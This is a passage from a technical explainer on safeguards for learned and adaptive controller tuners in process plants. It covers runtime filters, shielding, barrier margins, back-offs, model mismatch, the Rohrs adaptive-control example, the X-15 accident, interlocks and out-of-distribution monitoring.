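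Whether a runtime filter can correct the tuner's choice depends on the time constant in the filter's model. If the process's actual time constant has fallen from 100 to 50 seconds, the worst-case margin at a Kc of 1.74 is 1.15, as calculated earlier. Restoring a margin of 2 would require a Kc of about 1.00, below the permitted minimum of 1.11. A filter using the new time constant would therefore reject every gain in the permitted range, while one still using 100 seconds would accept 1.74.

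The two-stage screen that Mishra and colleagues used in their search is a filter of this kind, although only the short simulation and later scoring check the derivative gain. The stability check in *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* could also run before each change on a plant. The paper's separate penalty on very large gains could not serve as a filter, because it has a tenth of the weight in the training score and a good result elsewhere can outweigh it.

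Engineers can also give the tuner a menu of gains that they have already shown to be safe. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) tests this idea on a quadcopter with four ways of choosing from the menu. Over 40 runs, all four kept the aircraft's behaviour safe, so the safety came from the menu rather than the learning. The trained chooser scored best and switched gains least often, about 27 times a run. Building such a menu for a heater would still require a plant model.

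### Correcting each valve movement

A filter on the controller's output checks it at every control step. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide such a filter into a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback controller, and a rule for intervening. Suppose the controller proposes opening the steam valve to 70 per cent, the monitor accepts at most 62, and the fallback controller would choose 50. One kind of filter switches to 50, while another makes the smallest acceptable correction, to 62. Wang and colleagues warn that switching can make the output chatter when the main controller keeps pushing towards the limit. On a steam valve, this chatter would cause wear.

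The controller must receive the corrected valve position, or its integral term will wind up as it would if the valve were stuck. The tuner must also receive the correction, for the same reason that a gate must report a clipped gain.

A limit on a PID controller's output can be converted into a limit on its gains. For a given error and error history, the output is a weighted sum of the gains, so each output limit rules out all gains on one side of a flat boundary. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) derives a similar result for a class of mechanical systems. If the controller has a certain form, a safety limit on motor torque confines its parameters to a flat-sided region.

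Suppose the heater's integral term holds the valve at 50 per cent, the water is 6 °C too cold, and the filter allows at most 62 per cent. The proportional term can then add at most 12 points, which limits Kc to 2. When the error is zero, Kc has no effect on the valve, so the filter places no limit on it. An output filter therefore cannot check a new gain until a disturbance occurs, and even then it can only restrict the valve movements that follow.

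### Simplex and its backup controller

The Simplex arrangement combines a high-performance controller, which may be learned, with a simpler backup that engineers have verified and a rule for choosing between them. The high-performance controller acts as long as the backup could still recover from the result. Otherwise, the backup takes over. On the heater, the backup could be the PID controller with its fallback gain of 1.20.

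A filter that acts only when the temperature reaches its limit would act too late. Suppose the upper limit is 69 °C and the water is at 65 °C, but the valve has been 80 per cent open for the past 20 seconds instead of the usual 50 per cent. The heat from those 20 seconds hasn't reached the thermometer yet. The heater's model predicts 69.5 °C after another 20 seconds even if the filter shuts the valve immediately. The water is still inside the operating envelope, but no controller can keep it there. The filter therefore needs a smaller safe set, containing only the conditions from which some sequence of valve movements keeps the process within its limits.

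Engineers can calculate that set beforehand, or the filter can simulate the backup from each predicted state while the plant runs. The second method is called model predictive shielding. TU Dortmund describes a version by Hilde Gerold and Sergio Lucia, published in March 2026, that checks a learned controller's actions by forward simulation. *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding* uses a learned linear model to predict future states, which makes the calculation practical for larger systems.

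*A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (2025) uses a critic's prediction of future reward, instead of a simulation, to decide when to call the fallback controller. The fallback has to stabilise the plant but doesn't need to achieve a high reward.

### A feasible path back

A predictive filter doesn't depend on one fixed backup controller, because it searches for any sequence of actions that would work:

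1. It predicts the state after the proposed valve movement.
2. It looks for a sequence of further movements that keeps every limit and ends in a safe state, where a known controller can hold the process.
3. If such a path exists, it passes the proposed movement.
4. If not, it applies the nearest movement for which a path exists.
5. If the search fails, it continues along the last path it found.

This usually blocks fewer actions than Simplex, since a safe path may exist even where the backup controller would fail. However, it requires solving an optimisation problem at every control step. The stored path is also safe only if the plant follows the model or the engineers have left enough margin for the difference.

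Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, keep the form of this optimisation but learn its coefficients by trial and error instead of deriving them from a plant model. Because the form is fixed, they can formally certify that the learned filter will stay safe. In numerical tests, it was safer than a conventional predictive filter, intervened less and computed faster. The filter still has to be trained somewhere, which for a plant would normally mean a simulator, although they present the method as removing the need for accurate system identification.

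### A Lyapunov shield for an unstable reactor

A shield can also check single actions with the Lyapunov functions that set the gate's waiting time. These functions measure how far the process is from rest, and the shield accepts an action only if the model predicts that this measure will fall fast enough. This suits processes that run away when the controller does too little.

Suppose a reactor's temperature is x degrees above its setpoint. Without extra cooling, x grows by 10 per cent a minute, and each extra point of cooling removes 0.5 °C in that minute:

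next x = 1.1x − 0.5u

With V = x² as the Lyapunov function, the shield could require V to fall by at least 20 per cent a minute. At 4 °C above the setpoint, V is 16 and must fall to 12.8 or less within a minute. If the learned controller proposes 1 point of cooling, the predicted deviation is 3.9 °C, which reduces V only to 15.2, so the shield raises the cooling to about 1.65 points.

If the real deviation grows by 30 per cent a minute, that cooling leaves the reactor at about 4.4 °C, which is hotter than before. A controller that always supplied the minimum cooling would pass the shield's test every minute while the deviation doubled about every eight minutes.

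Neto, Capron and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor*, applied Lyapunov-based constraints to a learned reactor controller. They report that the method improved safety and stability and required little computation because it needs no additional optimisation. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), another process-control proposal, warns that Lyapunov and barrier methods often assume an accurate model.

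### A barrier condition on a tank

A barrier condition doesn't require the process to return to its resting state. It only makes the process slow down as it approaches a limit. Suppose a tank may be at most 90 per cent full, and let h = 90 − level. Then h is positive below the limit, zero at the limit, and negative above it. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, write the condition for each step as:

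h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ)·h(current state)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the remaining room h that the process may use in one step. The margin c allows for model error. With γ = 0.2 and c = 0.5, the pumps may raise the level by at most 0.2h − 0.5 percentage points per step. At a level of 80 per cent, h is 10 and the largest permitted rise is 1.5 points. Close to the limit, the permitted change becomes negative, so the pumps have to lower the level, which they can do by up to 2 points a step.

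A controller that always used the largest permitted net inflow would bring the tank to 87.5 per cent and hold it there, if the model were right. Now suppose a leaking valve adds 1.5 points a step that the model doesn't include:

| Level now | Permitted change | Level the model predicts | Actual next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | +1.50 | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| 83.0% | +0.90 | 83.9% | 85.4% |
| 85.4% | +0.42 | 85.8% | 87.3% |
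| 87.3% | +0.04 | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| 88.9% | −0.27 | 88.6% | 90.1% |
| 95.0% (settled) | −1.50 | 93.5% | 95.0% |

The level crosses the limit on the fifth step and settles at 95 per cent, although the condition holds on the filter's own model at every step. At 95 per cent, h is −5. The model predicts an h of −3.5, and subtracting the margin gives −4, which is exactly 0.8 times −5. At every step the model predicts that the tank will start to recover, but the leak cancels the recovery.

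If d is the unmodelled inflow, the settling level is:

90 + (d − c)/γ

Each point of inflow beyond the margin therefore raises the final level by 5 points. A γ of 1 would reduce the overshoot to 1 point, but it would let the controller approach the limit quickly. From 80 per cent, it could add 9.5 points in one step, and the leak would bring the tank to 91 per cent in that same step.

The leak is easy to correct for because it is steady. After each step, the filter can compare the predicted level with the actual one and add the difference to its next prediction. The tank would then settle at 87.5 per cent again. This correction wouldn't work for a leak that started suddenly near the limit, since the filter measures the error one step late. A separate high-level interlock would still act in either case, because it reads the level and doesn't use the filter's model.

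### How large should the margin be?

A larger c protects the tank from a larger leak, but wastes capacity when there is no leak:

| Margin c | Largest leak it covers, per step | Settling level with no leak | No permitted action above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 90% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 points | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 points | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 3 points | 75% | 85% |

With a margin of 3, the filter has no acceptable action at 86 per cent, although the tank is below its limit, because the condition requires the pumps to remove 2.2 points and they can remove only 2. The engineers have to decide beforehand what the filter should do in this case. Draining at full speed is sensible for this tank, but on a reactor the strongest available action could cause a different hazard. If the software reports an error and passes on the controller's original request, the extra margin has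 made the tank less safe.

Trakas and colleagues choose the margin from data. Their filter starts with a large margin known to be safe and tests several smaller ones while the system runs. After every step, it measures the error between the predicted and actual values of h and updates a score for each candidate margin. In their worked example, the score rises by 5 per cent when the error is within the candidate margin and falls by 45 per cent when it isn't. The filter accepts the margin once the score has grown from 1 to 20, which takes 62 steps if every error is within the margin. The threshold of 20 keeps the chance of a false acceptance at or below 5 per cent, however often the filter checks the score.

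An accepted margin has passed a test that, at some time in the past, the chance of exceeding it was below 10 per cent per step. Using the margin in future also requires a bound on how quickly that chance can rise. A single breach of the condition could cross the limit at 89.9 per cent full, though it does little harm at 80 per cent. The starting margin must cover every possible model error and always leave a permitted action, which is hard to establish on a plant. The experiments used simulated robots in corridors and mazes.

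In *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi*, Lu et al. (2025) make the filter stricter only where the model fits poorly. They demonstrate this on a small wheeled robot, which learned with little human intervention.

### Back-offs in a bioprocess

Process engineers often express the margin as a back-off, which tightens the limit itself. For example, a controller might have to keep a tank below 87 per cent when the real limit is 90. In *Constrained Q-Learning for Batch Process Optimization*, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues used back-offs with a learned controller for a simulated culture of cyanobacteria that produces a blue pigment. Every 20 hours of a 240-hour batch, the controller chose the light intensity and nitrate flow. Nitrate had to stay below 800 milligrams a litre, and the pigment could not exceed 11 milligrams per gram of biomass.

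Q-learning estimates the future reward of each possible action. Pan and colleagues trained additional networks to estimate the worst violation that each action would lead to later in the batch, so the controller can avoid an action that looks harmless now but makes a violation unavoidable later. They then simulated many batches and adjusted each back-off until 99 per cent of the batches met the original limit.

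| Controller | Batches that broke a limit | Final pigment score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, no back-offs | 82% | 0.169 |
| Learned, with back-offs | 1% | 0.166 |
| Model predictive control | 53% | 0.168 |

The back-offs reduced the amount of product by less than 2 per cent, a very good trade-off in this simulation. The comparison with model predictive control, which computes its moves by optimising over a model, is less informative. That controller was designed to meet the limits only on average, and engineers could add back-offs to it too.

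The 1 per cent figure also depends on how much the simulated batches differed. The stated variances for three growth parameters correspond to standard deviations of only about 1.5 to 2.4 per cent. A real culture could easily differ from its model by more than that, in which case back-offs calculated from these simulations might be too small.

### A fallback filter on a glue machine

Wu (2026), in *Probe-Conditioned Memory for Actuator-Deadband-Aware Koopman MPC in Industrial Sealing*, describes a controller with a fallback filter for a machine that lays a narrow bead of glue. The controller adjusts the air pressure to keep the bead 1 millimetre wide, but a deadband in the actuator absorbs small pressure changes before they reach the glue. A test of 16 pressure moves measures this effect before production starts, and the controller retrieves the most similar earlier run as a starting point.

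Wu's filter always enforces the limits on pressure and on each pressure change. It also tries to keep the predicted width within a tolerance of the target, set at 0.035 millimetres minus an allowance for prediction error. The allowance grows as the controller predicts further ahead. Suppose each step can add 0.02 millimetres of error and half of the previous error carries over. The allowance is then 0.02 millimetres after one step, 0.03 after two and 0.035 after three, which uses up the whole tolerance, so no predicted width is acceptable. The filter then skips the strict width check, favours actions that come closest to meeting it, and switches to a simpler controller if the learned one brings no improvement.

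This rule keeps the machine running, but it drops the width check when the model is least certain. That is reasonable for a cosmetic or sealing defect that an inspector can catch, but it would be a poor choice for a reactor's temperature limit.

In 60 simulated cases based on measurements from the real machine, the average width error was 0.0487 millimetres, compared with 0.2492 to 0.3956 for four conventional controllers. The bead was still outside the 0.035-millimetre band 52.1 per cent of the time. No controller broke the pressure limits, including the simple ones, so the test doesn't show that the fallback filter prevented a violation. Wu's tables don't include how often the fallback took over. One run on the physical machine, which Wu treats as a sanity check rather than a benchmark, stayed centred near the target.

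### Filters that need less of a model

*Efficient and assured reinforcement learning-based building HVAC control with heterogeneous expert-guided training* points out that most shields need a fully known model of their environment. Its shield for building heating and cooling doesn't need one, and in experiments it reduced temperature violations while energy costs stayed low. Buildings are a low-risk place to test this approach because a room that is briefly too warm does little harm.

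Funnel control avoids an explicit plant model by making assumptions about the plant's structure. Engineers choose a band around the setpoint, which can narrow or widen over time, and the controller reacts more strongly as the error approaches the edge. One simple version is:

gain = 1 / (1 − (e/ψ)²)

Here ψ is the half-width of the band. With a band of ±5 °C, the gain is 1.04 at an error of 1 °C, 2.8 at 4 °C and 25 at 4.9 °C. In theory the error never reaches the edge of the band, because the controller's response grows without limit as the error approaches it.

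*Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (Dennstädt, 2026) lists what this theory requires: the plant's internal behaviour must be stable, engineers must know how many steps of integration separate the input from the output, and the input must always push the output in the same known direction. The reactor that Bloor and colleagues simulated does not meet the last condition, because heating it above about 390 K reduces the product instead of increasing it.

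The water heater doesn't fit the theory either, because the theory assumes that the input acts without dead time. A purely proportional controller makes the heater unstable at a gain above 8.5, and the funnel formula sets a higher gain than that once the error passes about 4.7 °C. The temperature would then start to swing more and more widely near the edge of the band, where the controller is supposed to be most protective.

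Dennstädt also describes practical problems with funnel control on plants that meet the conditions. High gains amplify measurement noise, the control computer has to sample quickly, and nobody can calculate the largest control action beforehand without a model. The thesis therefore combines funnel control with a predictive controller that uses a model to plan efficient moves. The funnel controller corrects for differences between the model and the plant. In earlier simulations that Dennstädt cites, a predictive controller built on funnel ideas used smaller control actions than funnel control alone and could sample less often. The combined controller keeps the error in its band even if the model is wrong, provided the structural conditions hold and the actuator can supply the required control action. For example, if a slug of cold feed would require a heater's steam valve to open to 120 per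 cent, which is impossible, no gain or filter can keep the water temperature inside the band.

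## What happens when the plant leaves the modelled region?

The water heater's gain limit of 1.74 holds for a process gain of up to 1.5, a dead time of up to 30 seconds and a time constant near 100 seconds. A real heater can leave that region because the process changes, its equipment wears, or operators run it in a mode nobody modelled. The tuner can also push the loop out of the region even if nothing else changes. Each departure misleads a tuner differently.

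### Fresh catalyst

Feed quality, fouling and catalyst age usually change slowly enough for a tuner to follow, but the change back is often sudden. Suppose a catalyst loses half its activity in a year, which halves the process gain of the reactor's concentration loop. A tuner that keeps the response speed constant will have doubled Kc by the end of the year, leaving the gain margin unchanged. A maintenance crew then loads fresh catalyst over a weekend. The process gain doubles, and the margin halves before the tuner has taken any measurements. A gate like the heater's, which allows a 25 per cent change in 24 hours, would not let the tuner halve Kc until the third day. It would be safer for an engineer to restore the gains verified for fresh catalyst before the restart.

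In their 2025 survey of reinforcement learning in process engineering, Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a model's parameters from uncertainty about its form. Catalyst ageing mostly changes the parameters. They describe work by Zhang and Li in which a learned agent keeps updating the parameters of a predictive controller's model to reflect changes such as catalyst deactivation. Equipment wear often changes the form the model needs, and then no choice of parameters will make the existing model correct.

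### A sticking valve

Suppose the heater's steam valve sticks until the controller's output is 2 percentage points away from the valve's position, then jumps the whole way. Holding 60 °C requires the valve to be 50 per cent open, but it can only alternate between 49 and 51. The temperature therefore cycles forever. With Ti at 100 seconds, the heater's model gives these results:

| Kc | Swing either side of 60 °C | Length of a cycle | Valve jumps a day | Gain margin once the valve is repaired |
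|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.78 °C | 6.9 min | 418 | 6.5 |
| 1.74 | 0.65 °C | 5.2 min | 557 | 4.5 |
| 3.00 | 0.49 °C | 3.6 min | 810 | 2.6 |
| 5.00 | 0.38 °C | 2.7 min | 1,080 | 1.6 |

Each increase in Kc would reduce the temperature error, so a tuner scored on that error would keep raising it. Lowering Kc to 0.6 would widen the swing to 0.95 °C. But each increase also makes the valve wear faster, and a Kc of 5 would be unstable in the worst case the engineers planned for. The heater's gain range caps Kc at 1.74. Without that limit, the tuner would keep reducing the stability margin to mask a fault that only a technician can fix.

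### A drifting thermometer

Now suppose the valve works, but the thermometer's reading falls by 0.1 °C a minute relative to the true temperature. The controller opens the valve to compensate, and the water warms by 6 °C an hour. After an hour and a half the water is 9 °C too hot, which is the most the product tolerates, but the reading has stayed just below 60 °C.

The gap between the reading and the setpoint is the drift rate times Ti, divided by the product of the process gain and Kc. At a Kc of 1.20 the gap is a persistent 0.14 °C, which looks like weak integral action. Raising Kc to 1.74 shrinks it to 0.10 °C, but the water still warms at the same rate because changing Kc can't correct the false measurement.

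This may help explain the water-tank experiment mentioned earlier (Wen, Roberts, Zaidi and McLeod, 2026), in which a language model's changes to PID gains became irregular under sustained measurement drift. A tuner that treats sensor drift as a tuning problem has no correct setting to find, so it could easily move from one wrong setting to another. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* summarizes the experiment but gives no figures for the size of the gain changes. According to that summary, the language model failed to regulate the process at all when it operated the tank directly.

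### Low flow and start-up

The heater's gain limit covers water flows down to about two-thirds of normal. If a slow sales month cuts the flow to 30 per cent of normal, the process gain, dead time and time constant all rise to 3.3 times their original values. The loop is then unstable at a Kc of 1.74, which is within the permitted range, because the margin falls to 0.95. The loop is stable at the fallback gain of 1.20, with a margin of 1.38. No gain in the permitted range gives the margin of 2 that the engineers wanted.

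Start-up causes a different problem because the steam valve stays fully open while the water is cold, so the temperature climbs at the same rate whatever Kc is. A tuner that learns from this record will estimate that the gain has no effect, and may treat measurement noise as the effect of its last change. The gate already blocks new settings while the valve is fully open, but the tuner can still learn from this misleading data and act on it once the valve starts to close.

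In some modes, even the direction of the plant's response changes. This happened above about 390 K in the simulated reactor described earlier, where the learned tuner kept a gain of the wrong sign.

### A tuner that responds to its own oscillation

Suppose a tuner raises Kc by 10 per cent whenever the average size of the error over ten minutes exceeds 1 °C. The average is 1.3 °C both for a sluggish heater that sits 1.3 °C below its setpoint and for a heater whose Kc is too high and whose temperature swings 2 °C either side of the setpoint. In the second case, raising Kc enlarges the swings and the average error, so the tuner raises Kc again.

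This mistake is easy to prevent, because counting how often the error changes sign would distinguish the two heaters. More sophisticated tuners can make the same mistake without any visible oscillation to count.

### The Rohrs example

By the early 1980s, control theorists had proved that several kinds of adaptive controller, which adjust their own gains continuously, remain stable if engineers know the form of the plant model exactly. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) tested what happens when the real plant has slightly more lag than the model.

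The designer's model was a process with a gain of 2 and a time constant of 1 second. The simulated plant was:

G(s) = 2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The model omits the second factor, which behaves roughly like two extra lags of 0.07 seconds each. Most engineers would ignore these lags at ordinary gains.

The controller multiplies the reference r (the setpoint) by one gain, a, and the measurement y by another, k:

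u = a·r − k·y

Both gains change continuously according to the error e, which here is the measurement minus the output of an ideal reference model:

da/dt = −r·e, and dk/dt = y·e

In the designer's model, the loop is stable at any positive k. The extra lags make it unstable once k exceeds about 17. The simulations started with k = 0.65, far below that limit, and a = 1.14.

| Reference | Disturbance in the measurement | Result |
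|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable within 20 s |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| Constant, 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable within about 70 s |
| Constant, 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Unstable within about 560 s |
| Zero | Constant, 3.0 | Unstable within about 1,120 s |

At 16.1 radians a second, the plant's lag reverses the effect of each correction, so the adaptation amplifies the oscillation. A designer can keep that frequency out of the reference, but disturbances can still introduce it into the measurement.

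The fourth row is the most relevant to a plant, where setpoints stay constant for hours and small vibrations or electrical hum are always present. The disturbance appears in both y and e, so their product contains the square of a sine wave, which is never negative. Its positive average pushes k upwards, and a rises with it to keep the output at the reference. The output seemed to settle into a small steady ripple, but the gain kept drifting until the loop failed.

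A smaller disturbance only delays the instability. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output, so halving that disturbance makes the drift last four times as long. Rohrs and colleagues also found that filtering the measurement did not solve the problem.

Karl Åström, the co-inventor of relay tuning, offered another explanation in a commentary printed with the paper. A constant reference contains enough information to determine only one gain, but the controller was adjusting two. In steady running, any pair with a = k + 0.5 holds the output at the reference, so k = 0.65 with a = 1.15 gives the same steady output as k = 10 with a = 10.5. Nothing in the data favours the safer pair, so a small disturbance can move the gains along the line between the two pairs.

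Åström's remedy was to ensure that the reference contains a strong enough signal at low frequencies. If it doesn't, the controller can add small test movements or stop adapting. He summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues accepted that such signals can help, but warned that the controller may still tolerate only an extremely small amount of model error.

In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that the physical system would eventually become unstable and that the algorithms could not be used for practical adaptive control. In the 1985 version, they limited the warning to the algorithms as published and suggested using them only where a known stable backup controller or another safeguard is available.

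A learned tuner that keeps updating from routine operating data has the same shortage of information as these algorithms, although they are not reinforcement learning. A tuner that chooses its gains once and then switches off cannot drift like this. In Rohrs's example, the plant never changed. The rising gain took the loop out of the modelled region by making it respond at frequencies where the model was wrong.

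### Bursting

Sometimes the drift corrects itself without a trip or a breakdown. The loop starts to oscillate, and the oscillation provides the information the tuner needs to identify the plant's true response. The gains return to sensible values and the process settles, but then the drift begins again. Control engineers call this cycle bursting because long quiet periods alternate with short, violent swings.

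In theory, bursting is common in tuners that discount old data to follow a changing plant. Suppose a tuner reduces the weight of past data by 1 per cent at every sample. If the next 500 samples contain nothing informative, the old data keep only 0.7 per cent of their weight. A small disturbance can then move the tuner's estimate of the plant up to about 150 times as far as it would have before the quiet period.

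Plant staff could easily mistake the quiet periods for good control. They could also mistake the burst for an upset that the tuner handled well, since the gains are reasonable again by the time anyone investigates. A log of every gain would show that they had started to move before the process did.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew at up to six times the speed of sound. Its control surfaces worked well in thick air but had almost no effect at the top of its flights. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive system that adjusted the gains instead of using a fixed set. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the system raised its gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, then held the gain there by keeping the oscillation below a preset level. By design, the system operated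 with almost no stability margin.

Engineers didn't need accurate aerodynamic data to design the system, and over 65 flights the aircraft responded almost identically in very different conditions. But pilot commands and other stray inputs could look like the start of an oscillation, so the system cut the gain when the pilot needed it. At other times the gain was too high, and the aircraft's motions grew because of saturation and slack in the mechanism.

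Pilots generally didn't notice failures of electronic components in flight, partly because the adaptive gain compensated for them. NASA counts this as part of the system's reliability. It also means a fault could use up the system's remaining capacity without changing how the aircraft felt.

On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 crashed, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct the flight from radio transcripts. An electrical disturbance at about 26 kilometres slightly degraded control. The aircraft began to drift off its heading, and at its peak altitude of about 81 kilometres it was pointing 15 degrees to the right. It came down sideways and entered a spin at Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin at about 36 kilometres, but the aircraft was then in an upside-down dive, and the adaptive system began an oscillation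 that prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke up at about 20 kilometres.

Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft and its controller, representing the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one of the combined pitch and roll surfaces. The simulated aircraft drifted to a heading error of about 15 degrees, left its planned path near the peak, spun, and showed the oscillation in the adaptive gain. They suggest that the fault changed the aircraft too much for the system's gain adjustments to remain adequate.

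The match is impressive, but it shows only that such a fault would have been sufficient. The researchers chose the 80 per cent figure, and the simulation missed two events in the real flight: a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre was excessive, and the aircraft recovered from its spin.

They then replaced the old controller with a modern adaptive one. It completed the manoeuvre despite the same fault, and they claimed that it would have flown all of the programme's roughly 200 flights safely. That claim goes too far. The new design represents faults as a loss of control effectiveness and accounts for known limits on the control surfaces, so the test used the kind of fault it was built to handle. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) were more careful in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, writing that the interplay between controller and aircraft "might have led to" the instability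 and crash.

The dispute is mainly about how much the adaptive gain was to blame. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) examined the electrical, flight-control and instrument failures together and concluded that they substantially affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion. They also blamed oversights in the design of the pilot-machine interface. Nearly half a century after the crash, NASA's engineering safety centre still considered the adaptive system's failure modes an open question, and Dennehy, Orr and colleagues reviewed them to resolve it. On the reconstructed timeline, the oscillation in the dive came after the heading error and the spin, so the evidence that the adaptive system prevented the final recovery is stronger than the evidence that it started the accident.

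### Learned controllers on a changed plant

Most tests of learned process controllers under model error are milder than this. They usually change some parameter values in a simulator but not its equations. The most informative physical test described so far was on the two-tank rig, where overshoot on the altered equipment depended heavily on the reward used in training.

A controller trained on a simulator can continue training on the plant to correct for differences between the two. Bloor and colleagues describe a method by Petsagkourakis and colleagues for batch bioprocesses, in which the controller first learns on an approximate model and then adapts to the true process from batch to batch. They report that it outperformed a predictive controller based on a nonlinear model because it handled uncertainty and model errors better. But the controller needs results from the changed process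 before it can adapt, so the first batches after a change run on the old policy, which may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a spoiled batch.

The survey also warns that a common way of putting limits into reinforcement learning satisfies them only on average, which is typically not enough for an engineering system. A controller could meet an 8 bar limit on average by holding a vessel at 6 bar half the time and 10 bar the other half.

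Statistical error bounds don't necessarily reveal that a model has the wrong form. Schoellig and colleagues note that one standard method, Bayesian linear regression, becomes overconfident when its assumed functions are wrong. Suppose a reactor's heat release follows the square of the feed rate, x², but a program fits a straight line to data from x = 0 to x = 1. With thousands of measurements, the fitted line will be x − 1/6, with very narrow error bounds. At x = 2 the line predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4. More data from the old range would narrow the bounds further without correcting the prediction.

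Even less evidence supports the use of language-model tuners outside the modelled region. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* lists model mismatch and process uncertainty among the conditions its method still has to handle.

### What each protection still does

| Protection | Assumption that fails | What still holds | Likely first sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain range | The process gain, dead time and time constant stay within the worst case tested | The gain cannot drift without limit | The gain sits at the edge of its range, or a loop swings at a gain that used to be steady |
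| Bounded-change gate | Recent settings are still suitable, and slow changes are soon enough | A faulty tuner still moves slowly | Repeated requests in the same direction that the gate clips or refuses |
| Learned safe set | The same gains give the same response as in earlier trials | The fallback gains, if they suit the changed plant | A repeated trial falls outside the predicted bounds |
| Runtime filter | The real process stays within the filter's margin for model error | Fixed limits on valve position and speed | Prediction errors that all have the same sign, or more frequent corrections |
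| Interlock | The sensor is right, the trip acts in time, and stopping makes the process safe | A fixed response to a fixed condition, whatever the tuner does | More high alarms and more near-trips |

The gain range is the simplest of these protections and one of the most useful against drift. In the Rohrs example, capping k at 5 would stop the disturbance from pushing the gain any higher and leave a gain margin of 3.4 on the true plant. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues showed that bounding the adapted settings can make an adaptive controller robust to unmodelled dynamics. Their result covers linear plants whose internal states can all be measured, which excludes many process loops. A range also needs the right limits, as the heater at 30 per cent flow illustrates.

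The learned safe set is the weakest safeguard, because all of its evidence comes from before the plant changed. After a change, a gain that passed fifty trials may have no more support than an untried one. A runtime filter built on the same plant model as the gain range is likely to fail when the range does, so a plant with both may have less protection than two independent layers would give.

### Is the interlock always left?

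Engineers often defend a learned tuner by pointing out that the interlocks are still in place. This is a good argument when a bad gain raises the pressure at an ordinary rate and a separate sensor and valve stop the rise.

The tuner can invalidate the assumptions used to calculate the trip setting. The reactor's trip at 191 °C allows for a rise of 4 °C after the feed valve closes, as the unreacted material in the vessel finishes reacting. Suppose bad gains make the temperature swing slowly. During each cold half of the swing, the reaction slows while the feed continues, and the unreacted material builds up to two and a half times the modelled amount. When the temperature next reaches the trip setting, the interlock works as designed, but the reactor still exceeds its safe operating limit. If the thermometer reads 2 °C low, the trip begins at a true 193 °C. The reactor warms by 3 °C while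 the valve closes, and the leftover material then adds 10 °C. The peak is 206 °C, 6 °C above the limit.

The plant also tends to leave the modelled region when its interlocks are weakened. Start-up takes the plant outside the conditions the tuner was trained on, and it is also when staff are most likely to have bypassed a trip, as happened at Bayer CropScience. An interlock may also fail to protect the plant if it shares a drifting thermometer with the controller, or if a study of normal running missed the hazard.

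Finally, an interlock needs a safe state to move the process to. A heater has one, since shutting off the steam only lets the water cool. The X-15 had none in mid-dive, and some chemical processes have none for part of a batch, when stopping the stirrer or the cooling would be more dangerous than continuing. On those processes, engineers have to keep a controller working through the upset, with gains that suit the plant's condition at the time.

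## How can the system notice, and what should it do then?

A plant can act before the interlock does only if it detects that it has left the modelled region. Three kinds of monitor can help. An input monitor checks whether current conditions resemble the tuner's training data. A residual monitor checks whether the plant responds as its model predicts. A loop monitor checks for oscillation, or for a valve that has reached the end of its travel.

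### Familiar values in an unfamiliar combination

Suppose the water heater's flow averages 100 litres a minute with a standard deviation of 10, and its steam valve averages 50 per cent open with a standard deviation of 5. If the flow is 115 and the valve is 42.5 per cent open, each reading is only 1.5 standard deviations from its average, so an input monitor that checks them separately accepts both. But more water normally needs more steam, so the two readings together might mean that the feed is unusually warm or that the flowmeter is reading high.

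The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how variables move together. If two readings are a and b standard deviations from their averages, and their correlation is ρ:

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.9, the odd pair has a distance of 6.7, while a flow of 115 with the valve 57.5 per cent open has a distance of 1.5. If the training data follow a normal distribution, about one pair in a thousand has a distance greater than 3.7.

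The formula treats the data as a single cloud. If the heater always runs at either 60 or 100 litres a minute, a flow of 80 is at the centre of the cloud and looks familiar, even though the heater has never run at that rate.

Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, apply the Mahalanobis distance to beam profiles from a particle accelerator after a neural network has compressed them. When the distance is too large, their program switches from a learned controller to one that needs no model and searches for better settings within fixed bounds. The program identified the unfamiliar profiles that appeared when magnets moved, one kind of fault.

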